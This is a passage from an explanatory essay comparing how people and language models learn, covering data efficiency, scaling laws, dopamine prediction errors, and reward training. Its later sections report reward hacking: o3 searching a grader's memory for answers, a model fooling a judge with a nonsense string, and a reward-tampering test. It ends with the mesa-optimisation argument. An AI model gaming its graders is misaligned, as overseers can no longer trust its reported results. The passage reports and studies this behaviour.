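This comparison still overstates the child's data relative to the model's. The four bits per token count only what a reader couldn't have predicted from the earlier text, while the visual total counts the same kitchen table thousands of times. At the 16 bits it takes to store a token, the ratio drops to less than four. Patel estimates a much smaller total, tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens by adulthood. 100 billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, whereas the corrected estimate, at four bits per token, implies 3 million. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert a second of vision into tokens.

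Patel's better objection doesn't depend on the units. People born blind miss most of this data, yet they are generally as intelligent as everyone else. If a person can learn language and reasoning without most of the sensory data, its quantity can't be what makes people learn well. Sight may still help those who have it, and a blind child can learn about objects by touching them and hearing people talk about them. Patel makes the same argument about deaf people who sign and read, who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because signing is also language and he doesn't estimate how much of it they see.

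### How much data a larger network would save

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at around 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, the brain is about 20 times larger. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, so the brain's size might explain some of the gap in data.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard formula for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which also introduced a model called Chinchilla:

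*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants from hundreds of training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original estimation had stopped too early. Its corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366.

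Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its two penalties are:

Size: 482 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.348 ≈ 0.081

Data: 2,085 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.366 ≈ 0.075

Now suppose the network could have unlimited weights. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise from 0.075 to 0.156 without changing the total loss. That is a 2.08-fold increase. The data penalty is proportional to 1/*D*^0.366, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of:

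2.08^(1/0.366) ≈ 7.4

Even an infinitely large Chinchilla would therefore need about 190 billion tokens, more than 900 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

The result is similar for any model whose developers made the best use of their computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so 1% more weights means about 1% less data. At the best balance, such a swap leaves the loss unchanged, which means that *α* times the size penalty equals *β* times the data penalty. The greatest possible saving in data is then:

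(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

This gives 7.1 with the corrected constants and 8.5 with the original ones. Patel, who used the original ones, says about 10.

The saving in data is much greater for models that are small for the amount of data they train on, which developers often choose because they are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a cut of about 170-fold, which still leaves 90 billion tokens. The networks in self-driving cars may also be small for their data, because they have to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. Model size could therefore explain more of the data gap between people and models in driving than in language.

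There is also reason to distrust the formula in extreme cases. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its errors grow when size and data are badly out of balance, and an infinite network is as unbalanced as possible. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*:

*L* = (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵏ + *E*

Two networks with the same loss still have the same sum inside the brackets, so the formula for the saving stays the same, although its constants change. The saving is very sensitive to *β*. If *α* and *β* are equal, the saving is 2^(1/*β*), so a thousandfold saving would require a *β* of about 0.1, less than a third of the corrected Chinchilla value.

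Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about Patel's figure for a person, with no limit on computation. Adding weights and repeating the text eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the training text too closely. The researchers fixed this with weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. That recipe already used large models and repeated data, so the comparison differs slightly from the Chinchilla calculation, but it also suggests that extra computation saves far less data than it would take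 to close a gap of thousands of times or more.

### Getting more out of each example

Developers have had little reason to use less data, because collecting new text usually cost less than getting models to learn more from old text. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

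Ordinary pretraining leaves some information in its data unused because it treats documents as unrelated, although many of them discuss the same idea. In 2025, Yang and colleagues identified pairs of related documents in a training set, taught a model to write one from the other, and added the documents it wrote to the training text. On question-answering tests, this produced up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

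People may also learn more from each experience because they can imagine what would happen if they acted differently. An artificial agent can do something similar with a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions. The agent practises inside the world model, so it needs less real experience. Wang and colleagues' EfficientZero V2 (2024) uses a world model to learn Atari video games from 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score over 26 games was 1.29, and it beat the tester on 15 of them.

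The model scored about 62,000 on Asterix, where the human scored 8,500, but only 100 on Private Eye, where the human scored nearly 70,000. Most of the games it lost require a lot of exploration before any reward arrives. Dubey and colleagues' players relied on their knowledge of objects for this kind of exploration, so in these games the model may need prior knowledge rather than a better way of learning.

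In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap applied the same idea to Minecraft, where mining a diamond takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside it. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it did much better than earlier agents that used 100 times as much data. With the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

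These large reductions in data show that a network without human priors can sometimes match people on the same amount of real experience. However, the agent replaces real practice with imagined practice, and it isn't known how much people rehearse this way. Games also have fixed rules that a world model can learn completely. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving systems partly in learned simulators, and those systems still use far more data than a teenager learning to drive.

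### The argument from mathematics and coding

Ilya Sutskever argues that people have a better method of learning than models, rather than a complicated prior for each subject. His main evidence is how well people learn mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Vision is weaker evidence because, as he granted, evolution might explain it. He told Patel that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Patel pointed out that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but Sutskever's claim is about how well people learn rather than how much they know.

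The video game experiment weakens this argument because it shows that people can apply old knowledge to a new subject. Platform games are even more recent than mathematics, and people learn a new one in two minutes, which by Sutskever's reasoning should indicate a better learning method. Yet a different group of players took 20 minutes over the same game when its appearance kept them from using what they knew about objects and surfaces. Mathematics also offers plenty of opportunities to use old knowledge, since much of it concerns quantity, space and the order of steps. A fair test would have to remove those connections and see how well people still learned.

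It can also be hard to tell a better learning method from a richer prior. In McCoy and Griffiths's experiment with artificial languages, changing a network's starting weights let it learn from far fewer examples, with the same learning rule and architecture. A simple prior that helps with almost every subject would look like a better way of learning. Sutskever argues only against a complicated prior, so a simple one would be compatible with his view.

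He adds that neurons may do more computation than we think, which could make human learning harder to match. He says he has opinions about what the better method is but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can test them.

### Models with a child's supply of words

Researchers can compare models with children more directly by training a model on about as many words as a child hears. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best of these models. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability,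 so guessing scores 50%.

The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%. By this measure, a model trained on as many words as a child hears comes within a few points of an adult, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn language a million times more efficiently than models.

Models do worse on less common constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier in the sentence. Models trained on under 100 million words hardly do better than chance at forming such questions, and going from 10 million to 50 million words doesn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

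BLiMP scores may also overstate how well the models learn from limited text. Most of the models go through their training text between three and ten times, whereas a child hears a sentence once. A much larger language model wrote Cosmopedia, the collection that supplied a third of GPT-BERT's training text, so some of what the larger model had learned from its own data got in despite the word limit. But unlike children, the models never see what people are talking about, and nobody answers them.

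The type of text a model is trained on seems to matter surprisingly little. A model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on the grammar benchmark BLiMP as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. They may be right, but it isn't clear that children depend on such conversation either, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn their language.

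In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report that the most popular approach was to arrange the text from easy to hard, as a school would, but that changes to the network or its training task were more effective. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner in the 10-million-word category learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide as it trained. Adding pictures has been difficult, and in 2024 no entry that learned from both text and images beat the organisers' own models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth challenge, which extends the comparison to Dutch and Chinese.

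Charpentier and colleagues also found that models of this size can't reliably learn from examples in their context. They cite earlier research in which the circuits for this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 12 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood, yet small children pick up new words from a few examples. This difference is more informative than a gap of a few points on a grammar test because it concerns the ability to learn quickly rather than existing knowledge.

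Another way to limit the data is to train a model on recordings of what a child sees and hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life. They trained a fairly generic network to match the video frames with the words spoken at the time. When they gave it a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did much worse with pictures of objects from outside the child's surroundings. So a network with no special prior for language can learn what some words refer to from a small sample of one child's experience, but a two-year-old can also put words together and use them to ask for things.

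### New skills after pretraining

Patel argues that pretrained models learn new skills more slowly than educated adults, which would be surprising if pretraining simply made up for evolution and childhood. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers pay at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, marking schemes and explanations. A model trained by reward may also attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do an exercise once or twice.

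This is evidence of how much data developers use, which may be more than their models need. Patel himself explains that developers can be wasteful because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. Kim and colleagues found a clear case of such waste when they continued training existing models on mathematical text. A group of models trained repeatedly on a selection of 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, did better than the standard method did with 73 billion. But even 4 billion tokens is about 20 times the number of words a person takes in by adulthood, and few of those words are about mathematics.

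Models need much less data when they learn in context. They can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming tool after reading its manual once. If this is the fair comparison with human learning, the gap is small for any skill that a short text can explain. It remains large for skills like operating a robot arm, which people learn mainly by practice.

A direct test would give a pretrained model and an experienced programmer the same manual and exercises for a newly invented programming language, and count how many exercises each needed to reach a set standard. One copy of the model would keep the manual in its context, and another would have to learn the language by updating its weights. If only the first copy kept up with the programmer, the model's main problem would be storing what it learns rather than understanding it.

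## How reward shapes people and models

A reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it in both models and animals, so people often compare a model's training to giving a dog treats or praising a child. A language model that learns by reward may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a thirsty mouse can learn that sugar water follows a tone after about nine pairings, if they come ten minutes apart. How much the comparison helps depends on what a reward changes inside each learner, and when.

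### The temporal-difference error

How much an animal learns from a reward depends partly on whether the reward is surprising. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the psychologist Leon Kamin's experiments on rats that had already learned that one cue predicted an outcome. When Kamin presented a second cue together with the first, the rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it just as reliably, because they already expected the outcome. Later experimenters changed the size of the outcome when they added the second cue, and rats did learn about that cue. The difference between what a learner expects and what it gets is called a prediction error.

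In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to events that unfold over time. Their method uses a value function *V*, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from the present situation. At each step it computes the temporal-difference error:

*δ* = *r* + *γ* × *V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived. The discount factor *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

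Ilya Sutskever gave Patel the example of a chess player who loses a piece and doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the player's position is worth 0.60. Her opponent takes a rook, which leaves her with a position worth 0.20. Nobody has won yet, so *r* is zero. With *γ* at 0.99, the error is:

*δ* = 0 + 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.60 ≈ −0.40

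The player now lowers her estimate of the earlier position by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The next time she considers a move that leads to that position, she will rate both the position and the move slightly lower. Over many games, these corrections spread back from the loss of the rook to the mistake that caused it.

### Dopamine in monkeys and mice

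In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain cells in the midbrain signal this error. The cells release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between neurons change. In the recordings, as The Transmitter describes them, a monkey saw a light and then received some juice. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the formula matches what the cells did:

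| Event | Temporal-difference error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | Fire more |
| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | Fire more |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fire less |

Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine cells behaved this way. Other laboratories have found the same pattern in other species and tasks. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues found causal evidence by running an experiment like Kamin's, but using light to activate rats' dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the second cue after all, as they should if dopamine acts as an error signal.

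In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues refined this account with an idea from machine learning. They analysed recordings of dopamine cells in mice that received one of seven amounts of a drink at random. Some cells switched from signalling a worse-than-expected reward to signalling a better-than-expected one at small amounts, and others only at large amounts. If every cell had compared the drink with the same average, they would all have switched at the same amount. To explain the variation, the researchers proposed that cells differ in how they weigh good and bad surprises.

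Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9. A cell that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles on a prediction of 5. One that gives good surprises three times as much weight settles on 7, because 3 × (9 − 7) equals 7 − 1, and one with the opposite bias settles on 3. A reward of 5 is then lower than the optimistic cell's prediction and higher than the pessimistic cell's. Together, such cells can represent a range of possible rewards as well as the average.

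### A rival account

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), at the University of California, San Francisco, give a different account of what dopamine signals in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that an animal learns by looking back from a reward and working out whether a cue came before it more often than chance would predict. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), predicts much the same dopamine signals as temporal-difference learning in most experiments, so they designed eleven tests in which the predictions differed.

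In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average 12 seconds apart. The dopamine response rose in every mouse, whereas under the usual theory it should start high and fall a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and the sugar from three seconds to nine. The mice changed the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the cue stayed about the same, although discounting should have weakened it.

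Qian, Burrell and colleagues responded with their own experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Mice learned that one odour was followed by water 75% of the time. Some mice then began to get extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water, but always after a different odour. In both groups, only half the rewards now followed the first odour, so if the mice learned only by looking back from each reward, both groups should have lost confidence in that odour equally.

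The mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the first odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. In the other group, licking didn't change and the dopamine response fell less. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if waiting between trials also has a value. When water can arrive at any moment, waiting is worth more, so the odour is a smaller improvement over waiting.

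This result hasn't settled the matter. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published with it, says it reaffirms the prediction-error view, while *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature. Mice may treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly interchangeable. If so, what the second group had learned about the first odour could have been protected, because every reward still followed one of the two odours.

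Each model also doesn't easily explain some of the other data. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, written by a researcher on the prediction-error side, describes an experiment in which his group moved mice suddenly towards or away from a reward in virtual reality. Dopamine rose briefly after jumps forward and fell after jumps back, as expected if it signals changes in value. He reports that ANCCR doesn't reproduce this. He also points out that Jeong and colleagues tested only fairly simple versions of temporal-difference learning.

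The finding that is hardest for his side to explain came in February 2026 from the group that proposed ANCCR. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report playing mice a tone followed by sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed about 94 pairings to learn. With ten minutes between trials they needed about nine, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. Other mice heard the tone every minute but got sugar only half the time, and they learned from half as many rewards. The amount learned per reward was proportional to the time between rewards, and none of the standard temporal-difference models that Burke and colleagues fitted to the data could reproduce this.

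Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has found new support for the older theory. His team activated certain cells in the striatum and saw a burst of dopamine activity followed by a dip. The circuit in effect subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now. It did this even in untrained mice, so the ability to compute something like a temporal-difference error appears to be innate. Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group behind ANCCR, says the finding doesn't "totally rule out" his model, which also involves such a difference. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on this error, or even on dopamine.

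The usual theory is therefore still the best general summary of what these cells do, but it doesn't explain how fast animals learn. Both camps accept that a dopamine signal can come with a cue, well before the reward. This agreement matters more than their dispute for a comparison with language models, because most rewards for language models arrive only after the work is finished.

### How developers reward a language model

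In reward training, the grader usually scores a complete answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that compares the answer with the correct one or runs a set of tests. For a poem or a piece of advice, developers use a learned judge, which is another neural network. The judge may have been trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or it may be a language model with instructions for grading.

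A grade means little until the developer knows what to expect on that problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a simple solution in 2024, group-relative policy optimisation, and used it to train its reasoning model R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

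Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

Right answers: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then adjusts the weights to make every token in the two right answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

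The formula resembles dopamine signalling in that its numerator is the reward minus the expected reward. Success on an easy problem therefore counts for less than success on a hard one, much as juice that a monkey expects leaves the firing of its dopamine cells unchanged. But the formula has no *V*(next), so it can't single out the fortieth line of a proof as the step that made success much less likely, as losing a rook does in chess.

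Andrej Karpathy thinks rewarding a model only for its final result is a terrible way to teach it. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he describes a model that tries several wrong approaches before finding the right answer. Training reinforces the wrong approaches too, because they were part of a successful attempt. He compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw", since a long piece of work yields a single number as feedback. Turing saw the same limit in teaching by reward and punishment alone.

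The problem is less severe over many attempts than in any one of them. In the example above, suppose a pointless detour appears in one of the two right answers and three of the six wrong ones. Its total is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. A useful step that appears in both right answers and two wrong ones gets 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ 2.3. Useful steps therefore get higher totals, but separating them from the detours takes many attempts. Sutskever similarly expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks developers can achieve the same results more slowly without them.

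The obvious remedy is to grade the steps. According to Patel, DeepSeek's researchers doubted in their R1 paper that a network could learn to estimate the value of a half-finished solution, partly because a model often tries a wrong idea and then abandons it. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Many developers have tried using a language model to judge partial solutions, and Karpathy explains why that is risky. He recalls a case in which a model's reward for solving mathematics problems suddenly jumped to a perfect score. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on this string and happened to give it full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject one such string, but he expects that there will always be others.

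### Where the reward comes from

| | People and other animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the reward | The learner's own brain | A checker or judge outside the network |
| How often feedback comes | Throughout an activity, often before any reward arrives | Usually once, after a complete answer |
| What is innate | Some rewards, and probably the circuit that computes the error | None of it; developers choose the reward |
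| Learning from reward in use | Continues for life | Normally ends with training |

Comparisons with treats and praise get the first row wrong most often. A parent has no direct access to a child's reward system. The child's brain evaluates praise, and a teenager may find it embarrassing. A grade in a model's training changes the weights regardless of how the model would evaluate it, so it corresponds more closely to dopamine than to praise. This gives developers much more control than parents have, but a grading mistake also directly changes the weights.

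A brain also finds some things rewarding without having to learn to. Jeong and colleagues studied mice that had not been given sugar water before the experiment, and the mice licked it eagerly from the first drop. A developer can quickly replace a model's reward for correct answers with one for politeness, but nobody can replace a child's taste for sugar that way.

As for the last row, *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between feedback that shapes what an agent aims at and the agent's own choice of actions. In people, both happen at once. After a model's training ends, it still chooses actions, but a user's thanks or complaints have no lasting effect on it unless a developer later trains on them. A deployed model has nothing like the process by which a person in a new job gradually comes to care about different things.

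### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever suspects that evolution gave people something that language models lack. He cites a man with brain damage who remained articulate but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever interprets this to mean that emotions affect the human value function in some way that evolution hard-coded, and that people may need this to function in the world.

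He gave no name and wasn't sure whether the cause was a stroke or an accident. The details best fit EVR, a patient Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. EVR appears to be the "Elliot" of Damasio's 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Surgeons had removed a tumour from EVR's brain, along with part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. He scored well on intelligence tests afterwards. But he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, and he could spend hours choosing a restaurant by comparing seating plans and menus. Damasio noticed that EVR recounted all this without distress.

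Damasio proposed that feelings mark options as good or bad before a person has reasoned about them, and Sutskever makes a similar point in machine learning terms. Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card but, after penalties, produced a net loss of $250 every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and produced a net gain of $250 every ten cards. Healthy people gradually moved to the safer decks and began to sweat slightly before drawing from the risky ones, but patients with damage like EVR's did neither.

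The experiment shows a problem with how the patients valued the decks, but a lack of emotion may not be the cause. The risky decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn that they are good and then have to reverse that judgement. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the penalties came early, similar patients did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty may have been revising a value they had already learned. EVR's surgery also removed a lot of tissue, so the case can't show what the loss of emotion does on its own.

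Sutskever's suggestion also conflates reward and value, which the formula separates. In temporal-difference learning, the reward *r* is given and the value *V* is learned. Pain is a fairly good example of an innate *r*. Fear is more like *V* because it comes before any harm, though some fears need no learning. A mouse that runs from a looming shape is acting on an innate estimate of what is about to happen. It's plausible that evolution supplies a few such estimates and experience adds the rest.

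Patel asked how anything as simple as emotions could be so useful. Sutskever answered that simple mechanisms tend to work in a wide range of situations. He mentioned hunger, if it counts as an emotion, as one that guides people badly where food is plentiful. He also accepted that a model might learn something equivalent to emotions from pretraining. Text contains plenty of regret and alarm, and a model can predict that a character who has lost his savings will be upset. Nobody has shown that this ability guides a model's own decisions the way fear guides a person's. If it did, models trained on such text should abandon hopeless approaches to a problem sooner than models trained without it.

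### Whether people think by reinforcement

Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks, and thinks they use it mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. A person who solves a mathematics problem reviews the solution and decides which parts went well, rather than making hundreds of attempts and strengthening everything in the successful ones. Karpathy says language models have no equivalent of this review.

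Sutton, who helped invent the temporal-difference method, holds almost the opposite view. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he describes intelligence as taking a stream of sensations, actions and rewards and changing the actions to get more reward. Animals try things and see what happens, and he thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He calls language "a small veneer on the surface". He thinks a language model has no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say.

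That last claim is fair for pretraining, but not for training in which a checker grades the model. When Patel brought up models that solve Olympiad problems, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is a special case, because a learner can compute the consequences of its assumptions, while it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

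Much of the disagreement is about what counts as reinforcement learning. Karpathy objects to spreading one final grade over a whole attempt, which the temporal-difference error is meant to avoid. Burke and colleagues also showed in mice that animals don't need hundreds of attempts to learn from reward. Patel's own example is a woman who starts a business and finds out after ten years whether it has succeeded. She won't have learned much from that one result, but she will have lost customers and made good hires along the way, and a value function could learn from each of those events.

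Still, reward can't be the whole explanation. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They must have learned the layout without being rewarded for it. Sutton's wider view is consistent with this, because it includes learning to predict what follows an action. But if most of what a person knows comes from prediction, and reward mainly determines what they do with that knowledge, then Karpathy is right that reward has a limited part in thinking. Models are trained in a roughly similar way, with pretraining for prediction and a separate stage for reward, whereas a person learns both ways at once.

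### Reward and wanting

It's natural to assume that a system trained by reward will end up wanting reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not have anything to do with reward. He gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin:

1. The robot recognises some rubbish, picks it up and drops it in the bin.
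2. The button press strengthens the computations that produced this behaviour.
3. If none of them concerned the button, training has strengthened no tendency to seek the button.
4. When the robot later learns what the button does, it judges the button by the aims it already has. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, which gives the robot a reason to leave it alone.

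Turner argues that training favours systems that seek anything that always accompanies reward as much as it favours systems that seek reward itself. He is replying to the objection that training favours systems that get a lot of reward, and that a system that wants reward will get the most. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks bins or button presses. The rewards alone can't determine which of these the robot learns to want, so that depends on its inductive bias.

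Heroin provides a good example for Turner's side. Many people know that it would be intensely rewarding and have no wish to try it. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action, and people don't. Someone who has never taken heroin has never had reward strengthen that behaviour, and judges it by what they already care about, such as their children. Even people who try a drug often don't become dependent on it. James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994, from a large American survey, that 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it, and 17% of those who had used cocaine.

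Addiction is the main evidence on the other side. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a disputed theory that addictive drugs produce a prediction error without limit. With food, the error shrinks to zero as the learned value comes to match the reward. A drug that raises dopamine directly could keep the error positive even when the person fully expects the effect. If the error never falls below 0.5 and the learner adds a tenth of it to the drug's value after each dose, that value rises by at least 0.05 per dose and never levels off. Yet many addicted people badly want to stop. Their craving has not replaced their other aims, so addiction shows that reward can create a powerful want, but not that this want becomes the only one.

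Turner limited his argument to the family of training methods that includes group-relative scoring. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with him about a broad range of other algorithms. For example, a program that plans by predicting the reward from each course of action does aim at reward fairly literally. Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments, that a learner couldn't start out thinking about reward because it wouldn't yet know that reward existed. That may be true of a child, but a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reward training begins. If thoughts about seeking reward occur during training and precede a high grade, training will strengthen them.

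Models do exploit their graders. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but instead it searched the grader's memory for the correct answer and returned that. When asked whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no all ten times. o3 exploited the grader in less than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of tasks, where models generally couldn't see the scoring code.

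This rules out the explanation that o3 had misunderstood the task, but it doesn't show that o3 wanted reward. Training may have strengthened a habit of passing tests by any means that works, just as a pupil may learn to write whatever the examiner likes. A model that wanted reward for its own sake should also interfere with the reward when it can. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2024 with a model they had trained on a series of tasks whose grading could be exploited. They gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, and it altered the code in well under 1% of trials.

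That is some evidence for Turner, though it comes from one older model, and a model might leave the code alone for other reasons, such as expecting someone to notice. A model's chain of thought is also inconclusive, because "This should get a high reward" could express a motive or be a phrase picked up from text about AI. A better test would have a model choose between finishing a task for no reward and collecting the reward with the task unfinished. If the model reliably took the reward across many kinds of task, without being told to maximise it, Turner's main prediction would be wrong.

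## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained systems

Natural selection is another reason to doubt that a system ends up wanting whatever its training rewarded. For millions of years, selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Many AI safety researchers conclude that a model trained for one goal may likewise pursue another.

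### The contraception argument

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A woman passes on half her genes to each child and shares a quarter with each niece. If she forgoes having one child to save the lives of three nieces, she loses 0.5 and gains 0.75, so her inclusive fitness rises.

The argument runs as follows:

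1. Selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people who wanted things such as food, sex, affection and status. In the conditions of the time, pursuing these things led to surviving children.
3. Conditions changed. People kept pursuing the same things where they no longer led to more children, and didn't switch to pursuing fitness once they understood it.
4. Training a neural network is similar. An automatic procedure keeps whatever produces good scores, and nobody directly chooses the goals that form inside.
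5. A trained system may therefore acquire goals that bring good scores in training but lead somewhere else in new conditions.

The claim that people don't primarily aim to pass on their genes is hard to dispute. In most rich countries, couples have fewer than the 2.1 or so children they would need to replace themselves. A man who wanted above all to pass on his genes would volunteer to donate sperm, yet sperm banks have to recruit donors. Most objections are to the comparison with training or to the conclusions drawn from it.

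### From a vocabulary to a forecast

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A base optimiser, such as gradient descent, searches for a network that scores well. If that network also searches for ways to achieve some objective, it is a mesa-optimiser. "Inner alignment" is the problem of getting its objective to match the base optimiser's. In the human case, natural selection is the base optimiser and a person's brain is the mesa-optimiser.

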